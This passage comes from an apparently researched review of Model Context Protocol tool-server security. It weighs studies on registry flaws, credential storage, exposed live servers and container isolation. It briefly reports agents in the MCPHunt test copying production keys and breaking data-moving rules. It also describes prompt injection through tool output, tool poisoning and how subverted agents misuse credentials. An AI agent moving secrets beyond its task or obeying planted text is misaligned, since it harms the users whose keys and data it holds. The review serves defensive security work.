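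Guo and colleagues show that a registry's size is a poor guide to how many usable servers it offers. Of the 17,630 entries they began with, only 8,401 were valid projects: 8,060 servers and 341 client applications. Most of the others were placeholders, copies or abandoned work. The study's 11.2% figure measures a capability rather than a flaw, since 43% of those servers handled authentication and had good reason to call sensitive interfaces.

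Pynt's 72% is broader still because it includes servers that call an API, which is the purpose of most servers. Only 13% accepted text from sources that nobody can fully verify, such as emails or web pages, and 9% did both. Yosef classed those 9% as high-risk because planted text could trigger a powerful action within a single server.

The study's best-known figure is that a setup with ten servers has a 92% chance of being exploitable, up from 36% with two. Yosef did not disclose the formula. If people picked servers at random and the published shares held, the chance of having at least one server that takes untrusted text and at least one with a sensitive function would be about 22% for two servers and 75% for ten. Pynt's estimates are both higher, so they must depend on some further assumption. The concern about combining servers is still reasonable, because an agent can carry text from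 one server to another.

The security company Enkrypt AI cites the 92% figure as broader research consistent with its own scan, in which 28% of servers had command injection. That is more than 150 times Kraishan's corrected 0.18%. A gap of that size is more likely to come from how the scanners define and detect injection than from differences between the servers.

### Over-broad authority and excess privilege

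Kraishan's corrected 0.21% for over-broad authority covers only code in which a server gives itself too wide a scope, for instance by using a wildcard. The scan's patterns cannot detect the access that a local server inherits from its user, so the weather server described earlier would pass. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how many servers have excess privilege.

Inherited access affects much of the registry, because 73.1% of the version records declare a package that users can install. The 0.21% is a lower bound on one kind of coding mistake and does not measure how much access users grant.

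While setting up servers by hand, Hasan and colleagues found a clear case of excess privilege. A server for Apple Notes needed to read one database but required full disk access on macOS. The MCP scanner they used did not flag this because it relied on tool descriptions and ignored the source code. A code scanner could also miss the problem if the permission appeared only in the installation instructions.

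### Popularity as a guide to safety

Star counts, which people may take as a sign of a server's safety, had almost no correlation with the number of findings in the census (0.008). But high-severity findings were least common in the most popular tenth of servers, at 7.5%, and most common in the second-lowest tenth, at 18.6%.

About half of the scanned servers (7,156) had no stars, so the lowest four tenths by star count must consist entirely of servers with zero stars. Differences among those tenths cannot come from popularity, so Kraishan is probably wrong to suggest that servers in the second-lowest tenth may be visible enough to attract users but not reviewers.

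Popular servers also tend to have more code. After Kraishan adjusted for code size, age and a few other properties, the odds of a high-severity finding were about one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for a similar server with none. Stars may therefore say something about code quality, but most servers have too few for this to help. Together, the properties in Kraishan's model explained little of the variation between servers.

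### Changes after installation

A user normally decides once, at installation, whether to trust a server. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version and found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the description, address or another detail changed while the identifiers stayed the same.

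Most of these silent changes were less serious than they sound. Descriptions changed in 36.4% of the servers, but descriptions in this registry are at most 100 characters long, so many edits may only have improved the wording. The percentages also exclude servers with a single version, and across the whole registry about 21% of servers had changed something.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked the same registry for 89 days and found a similar level of change. Three quarters of the servers observed often enough never changed, and the most active 5% made 61% of all changes. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way, but the description changed in only 3.3%.

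More seriously, 370 servers, 4.2% of those with several versions, moved their network address to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan assumes most were routine moves to a new provider, but the registry record looks the same whether the owner has moved the server or someone else has taken it over. A client application that saved the old address may keep using it, while one that checks the registry again will send its requests, and any credentials in them, to the new host.

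Local servers can change without getting a new address. Li and Gao note that a common way of starting them downloads the latest version of the package each time, and the new code has the same access as the old code. They also found 516 listings that relied on GitHub account names that the original owners had deleted or given up. Anyone could register one of these names and replace the server behind the listing.

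Neither Kraishan nor Bharti could measure changes to the tools themselves, because the registry does not record tool definitions. A server that only read files last month could have a tool that deletes them today, with no change to its registry entry. A permission granted at installation therefore applies to the server's name, and the code, the tools and even the operator behind that name can change.

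Kraishan recommends that the registry record each version of a server's tools and that users be asked to consent again when the host changes. Until these recommendations are adopted, client applications can save the approved host and a digital fingerprint of the package, and warn the user when either changes. Waiting for the user's approval also delays security fixes. Restricting the server's access limits the damage from a bad update even if the user approves it without checking it.

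## Surveys of how tool servers receive and store credentials

Registry scans examine a server's published code, but users supply most of its credentials after installing it. Whatever a credential permits becomes part of the server's granted privileges (G). Researchers have studied credentials through documentation, leaked files, users' machines and source code. The percentages they report range from under 1% to over 50%, mostly because their studies count different things.

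### The path of a key

Suppose a developer wants an agent to update tickets in a project tracker. On the tracker's website, the developer creates an API key, a long string that the tracker accepts as proof of permission. The tracker determines which operations the key allows and when, if ever, it expires. The developer pastes the key into the client application's configuration file. Model Context Protocol documentation for Claude Desktop shows such a file, with a sample key in plain text among the tool server's environment variables. When the client application starts, it reads the file and launches the server with the key in the server's environment. The server attaches the key to each request it sends to the tracker.

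| Where the key is | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|
| Configuration file | Any program running under the developer's account, including other tool servers, and anyone who obtains a backup or shared copy |
| Environment variable | The client application, the server, programs that the server starts and, on many systems, other programs under the same account |
| Request to the tracker | The server and the tracker, if the connection is encrypted |
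| Log file | Anyone who can open the log, if the server prints the key in an error message |

The last row matters because, according to the Model Context Protocol debugging guide, client applications automatically capture what a local server writes to its error output.

The model does not normally receive the key, since the server adds it after the model has written its request. But an agent with a file-reading tool can open the configuration file, which brings the key into the conversation. This can happen without an attacker. *MCPHunt* (2026), a test of agents connected to several servers, describes an agent that copies a project to a new folder as instructed and copies the production keys with it. On tasks designed to create such risks, agents broke the test's rules on moving data 11.5% to 41.3% of the time, depending on the model.

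### Static keys and OAuth tokens

A key in source code reaches everyone who receives the code, and deleting it later usually leaves a copy in the project's history. A key in a configuration file stays on the user's machine unless someone copies or publishes the file. A key in an environment variable disappears when the process ends, but its value usually comes from a configuration file or a .env file, a plain-text list of variables that a program loads at startup. A survey may therefore count the same key as stored in an environment variable or in a configuration file.

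Li and Gao also found keys in public registry listings. Some server owners had misunderstood a template and pasted in their own GitHub tokens, which a stranger could use to alter the servers.

Most such keys are static credentials, which work for whoever holds them until someone revokes them. OAuth is a standard for delegating access without sharing a password, and it usually issues temporary tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) prescribes the following steps for remote servers that use it:

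1. The client application sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to an authorization server, which handles logins.
2. The client application opens a browser, where the user logs in and approves the requested scopes.
3. The browser returns a one-time code, which the client application exchanges for an access token.
4. The client application attaches the token to every later request, and the server must reject any token that was not issued for it.

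An access token might last 15 minutes, according to Arcade, a company whose engineer contributed to the specification. A thief can use a stolen access token only until it expires. The client application may also receive a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without another login.

The specification directs local servers to take their credentials from the environment, so a local server that reads a static key from an environment variable is following it.

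Even on a remote server, OAuth may protect only the connection to the client application. The server often connects to an outside service as well, and the specification forbids it to pass the client application's token on to that service. It therefore needs a separate credential, which may be a static key.

### What Astrix counted

Astrix, a company that sells credential security for AI agents, produced the best-known survey. For *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), the company searched GitHub and downloaded the README files of 5,205 repositories. These files explain how to install and use a program. A language model classified the credentials they described but did not read the code.

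By this count, about 88% of servers need credentials. About 53% use static API keys or access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. Another 26.4% mention credentials whose type the model could not identify. Among API keys, 79% reach the server through environment variables.

The unidentified group is large. If all of it used static credentials, their share would be 79%, and if all of it used OAuth, OAuth's share would be 35%. Static credentials would be more common than OAuth in either case, so the main finding is fairly robust to this gap.

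The exact percentages are less reliable. Skverer acknowledges that the model was probably wrong about whether some servers needed credentials at all, and gives no error rate. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real servers, so the percentages are probably based on about 3,600 servers, but *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for securing agents' logins, cites them as results from 5,205 servers. The 79% figure also doesn't show where users keep their keys, because the model had trouble distinguishing configuration files from the environment variables they fill.

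In the company's announcement, *Astrix Researchers Uncover Credential Risk in the Majority of MCP Servers*, Katz (2025) changed the meaning of the result by writing that most servers rely on "hard-coded" credentials. "Static" describes how long a credential works, while "hard-coded" normally means that someone wrote it into the program. A key that a server fetches from an encrypted store at every start is static but not hard-coded. A README that asks users for their own key suggests, if anything, that the developer left the key out of the code.

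OAuth is more common among remote servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found OAuth on 30.45% of 7,973 live servers, static tokens or keys on 29%, and no authentication on the rest. Zhou and colleagues measured how callers log in to a server, whereas Astrix mainly examined which credentials a server needs for other services, so the increase from Astrix's 8.5% does not show that OAuth is spreading.

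### Secrets in public configuration files

GitGuardian, which sells software that detects leaked credentials, monitors public code on GitHub. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, which the company published in March 2026, reported 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files from the previous year. GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it found them.

These figures show that people publish working keys, but not how often, because GitGuardian does not say how many configuration files it examined. The 8.8% is a share of the leaked secrets, not of servers or users, and it is a minimum because GitGuardian cannot test many kinds of secret. For comparison, the company found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits that year, more than a thousand times as many as in MCP files.

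GitGuardian lists Google API keys as the most common kind of working secret, at 19.2%, followed by PostgreSQL connection strings at 14%. Keys for three web search and data collection services made up another 34%. A thief with a search key can mainly run up a bill, but a database connection string may give access to a company's records.

For an earlier study, *A Look Into the Secrets of MCP*, GitGuardian scanned 3,829 server repositories listed in the Smithery registry and found at least one secret in 202 of them, or about 5%. This was only slightly higher than the 4.6% rate for all public repositories. Local and remote servers had the same rate.

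GitGuardian attributes many leaks in configuration files to setup guides. Popular guides tell users to put keys directly into the file, as environment variables or as part of the command that starts the server. Some examples for PostgreSQL include a username and password. A user who follows such a guide and later publishes the project folder may publish the key with it.

Deleting the file afterwards does not disable the key. Of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026. Organizations often hesitate to replace a key because they do not know which programs would stop working.

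### Copies on users' machines

A key can also be exposed on the user's own computer. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes this problem in several products. On macOS, Claude Desktop let every user of the machine read its configuration file. The coding applications Cursor and Windsurf did the same with their conversation logs, which can contain keys because some tools ask users to type them into the chat. A community-built server for the design service Figma saved the user's token in a file that other users could read and, with some system settings, overwrite. An attacker who substituted another token could cause the victim to save confidential designs in the attacker's account.

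Trail of Bits chose these products as examples, so its findings do not show how common the problem is. The file permissions alone also do not show whether other users could read the files, because the operating system checks permissions on the enclosing folders too, and those may block access.

On a laptop with one user, other programs are the greater concern. Stricter file permissions do not stop a program that runs under the user's own account, as every ordinary local server does. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes a scenario in which a code-formatting server also collects keys from nearby configuration files.

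Many servers' instructions lead users to store keys in plain text. In *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, Oliveira and Fiser analysed the code and documentation of 19,402 servers for Trend Micro, a security company that sells products for managing this risk. They found that storing keys in a .env file was recommended for 9,294 of the servers (48%). The other 52% are not necessarily safer, since the instructions for many servers say to put the key in the client application's configuration file instead.

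Keys also accumulate in several places. GitGuardian analysed data that malicious software packages stole from 6,943 machines in the Shai-Hulud 2 attack and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell settings, build output and tool caches. More than half of the machines (59%) were automated build systems, so personal laptops may differ. Still, removing a key from one configuration file may leave several copies that a local server can read.

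### Servers that authorise once and serve any caller

If a tool server will act for anyone, an attacker can use its credentials without stealing them. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this problem caller identity confusion in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*. One of their examples is a Slack tool server that logs in with a powerful token when it starts, then uses that token for every call, no matter who makes it. Slack receives valid requests from an authorised account and cannot tell which ones came from an unauthorised caller.

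The researchers used software to trace the code of 6,137 servers from each tool call to any sensitive operation it could trigger, such as running a command or opening a file. The software searched for a check that the specific caller had permission. Where the code was ambiguous, they ran the tool to see whether the call succeeded. They concluded that 2,846 servers (46.4%) had missing or inadequate checks.

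Adding up the categories in the paper gives a more detailed picture:

- 1,639 servers had tools that checked authorization while running but did so inconsistently or relied on remembered state.
- 1,279 had tools with no check at all.
- 242 had tools that checked once, stored the result and reused it for later calls.

Some servers appear in more than one group. The paper's title describes a pattern in which one authorization leads to unlimited later use. This pattern is clearest in the smallest group, although some of the 1,639 servers may behave similarly. The paper's percentages imply that the breakdown covers only about 5,400 servers, which would raise the share with inadequate checks to about 53%.

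The study includes local servers, which other computers normally cannot reach, so neither percentage measures how many servers a stranger could misuse. The missing check becomes dangerous if someone exposes such a server to a network. In a separate analysis of 87 MCP projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, Huang and colleagues found eight (9%) with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

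The researchers do not consider this a flaw in the MCP specification, since developers decide how long an authorization lasts and who can use it. They recommend tying each session to a particular caller and checking every call against it. This would stop a different caller, but a subverted agent would pass the check because it uses the legitimate client application.

### Why 53% and 0.26% are compatible

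Kraishan's census looked for mistakes in developers' code and found insecure handling of secrets in only 0.26% of servers. The 53% from Astrix does not contradict this, because Astrix looked for the kind of key a server needs. A server that reads a long-lived key from an environment variable counts towards the 53% but not the 0.26%. Kraishan designed the scanner to ignore the names of environment variables and the sample keys in vendors' documentation. Neither study examined the configuration files on users' machines.

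*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) reports that 1,317 servers, or 12.4%, risk leaking private data. These servers contain code in which sensitive information, including credentials, could flow to a place where it might leak.

| Source | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Skverer | A README that describes a static credential | 53% |
| Oliveira and Fiser | Code or documentation that recommends a .env file | 48% |
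| *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* | Code that could leak private data of any kind | 12.4% |
| GitGuardian, earlier study | A repository containing at least one secret | about 5% |
| Kraishan | Insecure handling of secrets in code, after correction | 0.26% |

The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile, because both cover developers' own repositories. Kraishan's scanner skipped some files, including tests and demonstrations, where developers may be more likely to leave keys. GitGuardian used detectors built specifically to find secrets. These differences could explain much of the gap, but nobody has run both scanners on the same servers.

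### What vaults, short lifetimes and narrow scopes prevent

A vault stores credentials in encrypted form and releases them to approved programs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to supply keys through environment variables instead of code, and to use a vault instead in production. Astrix and Trend Micro each published a small program that fetches the key from a vault and then starts the server with the key in an environment variable.

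The Astrix program removes the plain-text copy of the key from the configuration file, so a published project folder or stolen backup no longer reveals it. Skverer writes that the program leaves no exposed secrets on the machine, but the running server still has the key in its environment, so a malicious server would receive it as before. Skverer acknowledges that the program does not narrow the keys' scope or shorten their lifetime.

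A stricter design keeps the key away from the agent's code altogether. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a vault that works this way, made by their employer, Corvic AI. The agent's code names the service to call, and a trusted component outside the code's sandbox adds the key to the request, but only if the request goes to that service's configured address.

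All 16 checks the researchers ran in September 2026 had the expected security result. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code that sent it could not find the key in its environment variables, its request or the 12 file locations tested. Requests to other websites did not carry the key. A connection to an economic data service failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request, but this did not expose the key. The test was small, and the researchers did not check what happens when a website redirects a request to another address.

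Hiding a key from an agent does not limit what the agent can do with it. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score several threats from 1 to 25, before and after adding the vault. The score for finding a key in the running system fell from 20 to 4, but that for a connection with too many privileges fell only from 20 to 15. If the key allows deletion, a subverted agent can ask the vault to authenticate a deletion without seeing the key.

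Short token lifetimes reduce the harm from theft. A token that expires after 15 minutes is of little use to someone who finds it in an old log, whereas many of the keys that leaked in 2022 still work. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that long tasks make short lifetimes harder to maintain. The July 2026 version of the MCP specification describes how client applications can request refresh tokens, which usually last longer than access tokens and so must be stored securely by the client application. Expiry gives little protection against a subverted agent, which can act while the token is valid and may gain more time when the client application renews it.

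Narrow scopes limit what a thief or a subverted agent can do with a credential. For example, a read-only database login cannot be used to delete records. But the service has to offer such restrictions, because a tool server cannot narrow a key that is issued only with full access. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of API keys exposed on websites, recommends that services issue keys with minimal permissions and require explicit approval for sensitive operations.

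The Model Context Protocol specification recommends a similar approach for OAuth. A client application should request only the scopes that the server specifies for the current operation, and request more when a later operation needs them. If the server specifies none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, so the access it requests depends on how carefully the developer wrote that list. When the client asks for an additional scope, it also requests the earlier ones again to avoid losing them. Permissions can therefore accumulate during a long session, and an agent subverted near the end may have access to all of them.

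## Tests of live servers on the public internet

Whether a server accepts calls from strangers depends partly on settings that are not in its source code. An operator can turn off a login check, or put a server without one behind a gateway, a separate program that requires a login. The operator may also be running an old version. The security company OX Security writes in *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) that a remote server can run code entirely different from the code in its public repository. A live test avoids these problems by sending requests to the running server and recording the replies.

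The shallowest live tests complete only the protocol's opening handshake, which confirms that a tool server is present. Deeper tests request the list of tools. A server that lists its tools for anyone may still require a key to call them, and some listed tools may not work at all. Researchers have to call a tool to find out whether the server blocks access, but calls can change data or cost the operator money, so many stop at the list.

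Even a successful tool call usually reveals little about what else the server's process could reach on its host machine. Live tests are therefore better at showing who can use a server's privileges than what those privileges include.

### Four runs in July 2026

Padilla, an independent researcher, went as far as calling tools. Padilla collected candidate addresses from eleven public sources, including registries, package indexes and internet-scanning services, and attempted the handshake with each.

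| Run | Candidate addresses | Confirmed servers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Not recorded | 72 |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 |

The four runs together confirmed 640 different servers, many of which appeared in more than one run. Padilla ran the full set of tests on 414 of them. The others rejected every request, replied in the wrong format or had gone offline.

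The testing software has 34 modules, 13 that analyse what a server publishes about itself and 21 that interact with it. Padilla left out tests for denial of service, which could have disrupted the servers. A server can appear in several rows of the results:

| Kind of weakness | Servers flagged, of 414 |
|---|---|
| Weak or missing authentication | 380 |
| Accepting malformed protocol messages | 52 |
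| Tool poisoning | 47 |
| Command injection | 38 |
| Input rules that a caller can bypass | 31 |
| Fetching addresses that should be off limits | 29 |
| Access to files or data outside the intended set | 24 |
| Prompt injection through tool output | 22 |
| Exposed tokens or other secrets | 18 |
| Signs of supply-chain problems | 14 |

Automated modules produced these results, and Padilla has not yet measured their precision. They detected command injection in 9% of the servers tested, about 50 times Kraishan's corrected rate for the official registry. The two samples differ, but Kraishan's raw count for the same weakness was six times too high, so many of the 38 detections may be false alarms. Tool poisoning was also far more common in Padilla's tests than in Kraishan's census, which found none. One reason may be that a live test can detect a tool definition that changes during a session.

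Padilla checked the high-confidence findings by hand and built demonstrations to confirm that the serious ones were exploitable. This left 68 reportable vulnerabilities. One server can have several, so this is not a count of servers. According to the paper, the 68 reports came from about ten weeks of research, so some may predate the July runs.

Three of the published cases show the range:

- **lectorium-corpus-mcp**, a document search server, let a caller's input alter a database query. The maintainer has released a patch.
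- **epwforge**, a document-processing server, would fetch any address it received, possibly including an internal cloud service that issues credentials. The fix limits it to approved sites.
- **frootai** let a caller's text change the instructions given to its language model. A patch now neutralises such text.

The evidence for the second case is weaker than the paper suggests. Padilla deliberately retrieved no content, and inferred that the server could reach the credential service because the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay suggests that the server attempted a connection, but a failed connection can also take a long time.

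Padilla reported the vulnerabilities through GitHub's security advisories, which notify a project's maintainers privately, and gave maintainers 90 days before publication. When private reporting was unavailable, Padilla posted a notice on the project's page instead. At the time of writing, 19 advisories were public and 49 were still under embargo, so outsiders could check fewer than a third of the findings. Some maintainers released a fix within 24 hours, while others did not reply for weeks. A few had abandoned projects whose servers were still running.

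### No OAuth and no credential

Padilla found no OAuth on 380 of the 414 tested servers (91.8%). Some of the 380 required a static token or an API key instead, although the paper sometimes calls the whole group "unauthenticated". In the third run, 106 of 464 servers (23%) required no credential at all and exposed tools that anyone could call directly. Some of the other servers were hardly better protected, because their tokens were empty or easy to guess.

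The 91.8% figure is also likely too high for remote servers in general. A server that requires OAuth normally refuses an unauthenticated first request, but Padilla's software confirmed a server only if it received a valid reply to that request. The method therefore tended to exclude servers that used OAuth properly.

Zhou and colleagues designed their study to measure authentication. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two internet-scanning services and confirmed 7,973 live servers with a handshake. Two researchers reviewed 100 of these and found only one that was not a tool server. Tools were exposed without authentication on 3,233 of the 7,973 servers (40.55%). OAuth was missing from 69.55%, well below Padilla's 91.8%.

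In an early count in July 2025, the security company Knostic found 1,862 exposed servers. It checked 119 by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without authentication. The most recent figures come from *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026), an engineer's blog post based on data from the AllMCPs directory.

| Source | Date | Servers | What required no credential | Share |
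|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knostic | July 2025 | 119 | Listing the tools | 100% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | Access to the tool interface | 41% |
| Padilla | 21 July 2026 | 464 | Calling a tool | 23% |
| Aleinikov | 30 November 2026 | 8,774 | Listing the tools | 53% |

These figures do not form a trend. The drop from 100% to 41% is not evidence that operators improved their security, because Knostic confirmed each server by getting a valid reply without a credential, which mostly selects open servers. Some servers list their tools for anyone but require a key for each call, which could explain part of the gap between Padilla's 23% and Aleinikov's 53%.

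Some servers are open on purpose. Cruz's *It's 2 AM* describes a scan by the security company Bitsight that found roughly 1,000 servers requiring no authorization, a few of which only gave access to public documentation. In a random sample of open servers, Zhou and colleagues found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, was a customer-management server intended for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Fewer servers therefore expose something valuable than are open, but a single one that does can cause serious harm.

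### Tools that run commands

The most serious exposure in Padilla's study is the 687 tools across the 640 confirmed servers that run shell commands without access controls. If the server runs under a developer's ordinary account, a stranger who calls such a tool can access whatever the developer can.

The 687 are tools, not servers, and one server can offer many. Padilla identified them from their names, descriptions and inputs and sent nothing beyond harmless test commands, so some of them may not work. The count is also hard to reconcile with the number of servers that required no credential. If the third run's 23% held for all 640 servers, about 146 would accept calls from anyone, and each would have to offer nearly five command-running tools on average. Either a few servers offer many such tools or some of the 687 do require a credential.

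*MCP Servers on the Internet*, a report by the internet-scanning company Censys, also gives the figure 687, but for services whose tool names suggest control of the underlying system, in a larger sample from April 2026. The match may be a coincidence, and the two figures do not confirm each other. About 90 servers in the Censys data had tools explicitly named for running commands. Censys did not call any tools and warns that some may be dummies or require a separate token.

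One server in the Censys data was apparently running on someone's laptop. It advertised tools for using a full command shell, controlling other applications and reading the clipboard. OX Security reports in The Hacker News that 0.45% of the 5,095 server hostnames it analysed, or about 23, used consumer tunnelling services, which make a program on a personal machine reachable from the internet. Such a server can give strangers the access that a local server normally gives only its own user.

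### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

A server that requires OAuth can still have an insecure login. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. Their software raised 379 alerts, and they confirmed 325 of them by hand. That precision, about 86%, is much higher than most registry scanners achieve.

The most common flaw, found on 114 of the 119 servers, let anyone register a new client application with any return address. An attacker who got a user to approve a misleading request could then receive the one-time code from the OAuth login, which should go only to the user's client application, and take over that user's session. Eighty-one servers, many of them among those 114, did not enforce a check that ties the code to the application that requested it. Zhou and colleagues recommend restricting return addresses, always enforcing the check and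 showing users where the code will go. The researchers notified the affected vendors, and nine of the vulnerabilities now have entries in the public CVE catalogue.

The finding that every server was flawed applies to a small and unusual group of 119. Zhou and colleagues began with 2,428 servers that used OAuth and kept the 1,118 that let client applications register automatically. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no login, 573 they could not test and 7 that behaved abnormally. The untestable servers included 316 with strict company access controls, which may well be better protected than the 119 they tested.

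The duplicates also affect the study's main percentages. More than a third of the 1,118 servers were repeated deployments or several addresses for the same service, and the researchers removed them only for the OAuth tests. If the full set of 7,973 servers contains a similar share of duplicates, an operator with many copies of one server has a large influence on the 40.55% figure.

### Servers that disappear

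Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer answered as tool servers three days later. Padilla attributes this to short-lived deployments, such as previews of unfinished software, automated test runs and laptops that go offline.

The scan may account for part of the loss. If servers came and went at a steady rate, about as many should appear as disappear, but the fourth run found only 25 that the third had not. Between the second and third runs, the number of confirmed servers more than tripled, although the candidate list grew by only 13%. The first two runs confirmed at most 212 different servers, and the run totals imply that 151 of them were missing from both later runs. Such large swings suggest that the scan did not reliably find running servers. A server that was restarting or slow to reply would have counted as gone.

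Measured turnover also depends on where researchers find the servers. Aleinikov reports that only 6% of the hosted servers added to the AllMCPs directory in September 2026 were offline by 30 November. The directory had already removed 16% of that month's listings as spam or duplicates, and people who list a server probably intend to keep it running.

When turnover is high, the percentage of open servers in a combined list of scans can differ from the percentage at any one moment. Suppose that 100 servers run permanently and require a login, while another 100 are temporary, require no login and are all replaced between scans. At any moment, half of the running servers are open, meaning they require no login. Four combined scans, however, would list 100 permanent and 400 temporary servers, 80% of them open. Padilla's 640 servers are a combined list of this kind, and the 414 tested servers came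 from it. The figure of 106 out of 464 describes a single run.

Padilla expects rates to be reproducible even when individual servers are not. The last three runs give this some support, with 12%, 9% and 12% of confirmed servers rated critical. The 23% figure for servers that required no credential comes from a single run, so it cannot be compared in the same way.

Servers rated critical were more likely than the others to stay online. Of the 41 rated critical on 21 July, nine (22%) were gone three days later, compared with 43% of the others. Padilla suggests that people rely on these servers for real work. The nine that disappeared may not have been fixed, since the same code can return at a new address.

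OX Security found that 2.3% of the 5,095 hostnames it examined no longer led to a server. Six were on expired domains that anyone could buy, and the buyer would receive requests from any agent still set up to use the old server.

### The size of the public population

Censys began scanning for tool servers on 24 April 2026 and had found 12,520 services at 8,758 internet addresses by 28 April. On 6 May its count was over 21,000, about two thirds higher. Few technologies grow that much in eight days, so most of the increase probably came from the new scanner covering more of the internet.

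Padilla's 640 confirmed servers are about 3% of the Censys total, and the 414 tested ones are about 2%. The main problem is that the sample was not random. It consisted of servers that the eleven sources led to, that replied during a scan and that allowed testing, and Padilla writes that the resulting bias cannot be bounded. The small size matters less, since a random sample of 414 would put most percentages within about five points of the true value.

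The Censys total does not count separate operators or products either. About 43% of the services offered exactly the same tools as at least one other service, and a single address hosted 177. Another 9% advertised no tools or data. Some services were probably decoys, which researchers set up to attract and record attacks. One appeared to expose a company's production database settings and keys, but Censys concluded the data was most likely fabricated.

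TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* reports much lower counts, rising from 492 exposed servers in July 2025 to 1,467 in 2026. Knostic found nearly four times as many as TrendAI in July 2025, and Censys later found more than eight times TrendAI's 2026 figure. Comparing one company's early count with another's later count would therefore mix growth with differences in method.

### Servers that outsiders cannot reach

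None of these scans can detect local servers, which may be most deployments, according to Padilla. The scans also miss servers inside company networks. Cruz warns that those servers may be as open as the public ones and could help an intruder who is already inside the network.

Pluto Security, which monitors AI tools on its customers' computers, has data on part of this hidden population. In August 2026 it reported that the median organisation had 288 distinct tool servers across its employees' computers, and the median computer had three. Among computers with at least one server, 57% ran a server locally, 86% connected to a remote one, and 43% did both.

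These figures come from a vendor's own customers, who may use more AI tools than most organisations or worry more about them. Pluto Security does not state how many organisations the median covers. Its estimate that the number of distinct servers grew by 72% to 98% between May and August is based on only four customer environments. However, an inventory taken on the machines can include local servers, which internet scans cannot detect.

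The inventory also suggests that agents in these organisations routinely read text from strangers. Pluto Security reports that 82% of installations were of servers that normally bring in text written by someone else, such as search results, emails and support tickets. This is far above the 13% in Pynt's study, partly because Pluto Security counted every installation, so widely used servers count many times, and partly because its broader definition includes software documentation and logs.

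## Container research: what isolation provides and what configuration gives back

A tool server's access to its host machine depends on how someone starts it. A container can limit the server to a small part of what its user can access, but a few configuration settings can restore most of that access. Vendors' documentation and security advisories explain what each setting does, but nobody appears to have published a count of the container settings that tool servers use in practice.

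### How a container restricts a process

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware, and other programs must ask it to open a file, send data or start another program. The processes in a container are ordinary processes whose requests the kernel treats more strictly. They start from an image, a package that holds a program and the files it needs. Docker, the company behind one of the most common container systems, describes the main restrictions in its security documentation:

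- Namespaces give the processes their own view of files, other processes and the network. A program cannot open a file or stop a process that is missing from its view.
- Control groups limit the memory, processor time and disk activity that a container can use. They prevent one container from bringing down the machine, but they do not protect data.
- Linux divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into separate units. Docker removes most of them by default, so root inside a container normally cannot load code into the kernel or attach disks.
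- Filters reject certain kinds of request to the kernel. Two Linux security modules, AppArmor and SELinux, can add rules about which files and other resources a program may use.

Running the weather server in a container with Docker's default settings removes most of its excess file access but much less of its excess network access. The server can read the files in its image but not the developer's documents or saved keys. It can still contact outside addresses unless someone prevents it, and Docker compares containers on one machine to computers plugged into a common switch.

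All containers on a machine use the same kernel. A request that passes the filters reaches kernel code that also serves every other program, so a bug there can let a container affect things outside it. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. On Mac and Windows computers, Docker Desktop runs its containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so they share the virtual machine's kernel rather than the computer's own. Any folder the user mounts is still the real folder on the computer.

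Docker's container engine, the program that creates the containers, runs as root unless the user chooses a "rootless" mode. On request, it will share any folder with a container, including the machine's entire disk, and let the container change everything in it. Docker therefore warns that only trusted users should control the engine.

### Settings that return access to the host machine

Hardening guides warn about a fairly stable list of settings.

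| Setting | What the container gains | Safer setting |
|---|---|---|
| Running as root | Full control inside the container and, often, root's rights over mounted files | An ordinary account inside the container |
| Privileged mode | Nearly all administrator powers, and the machine's devices | Leave it off, remove all powers and add back only those the program needs |
| Mounted home folder or credential files | Documents, source code and saved keys | Mount only the necessary folder, read-only where possible |
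| Access to the engine's control socket | The ability to start new containers with any settings | Do not mount the socket |
| The host machine's network | Services that accept connections only from the same machine | A separate network for the container, with a list of allowed addresses |

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers across many machines, turns most of this list into rules in its *Pod Security Standards*. The standards have three levels. Privileged allows everything. Baseline forbids privileged mode, host folders and the host's network, but allows root and up to 13 administrator powers. Restricted also requires a non-root account and a filter on kernel requests, and allows only one administrator power.

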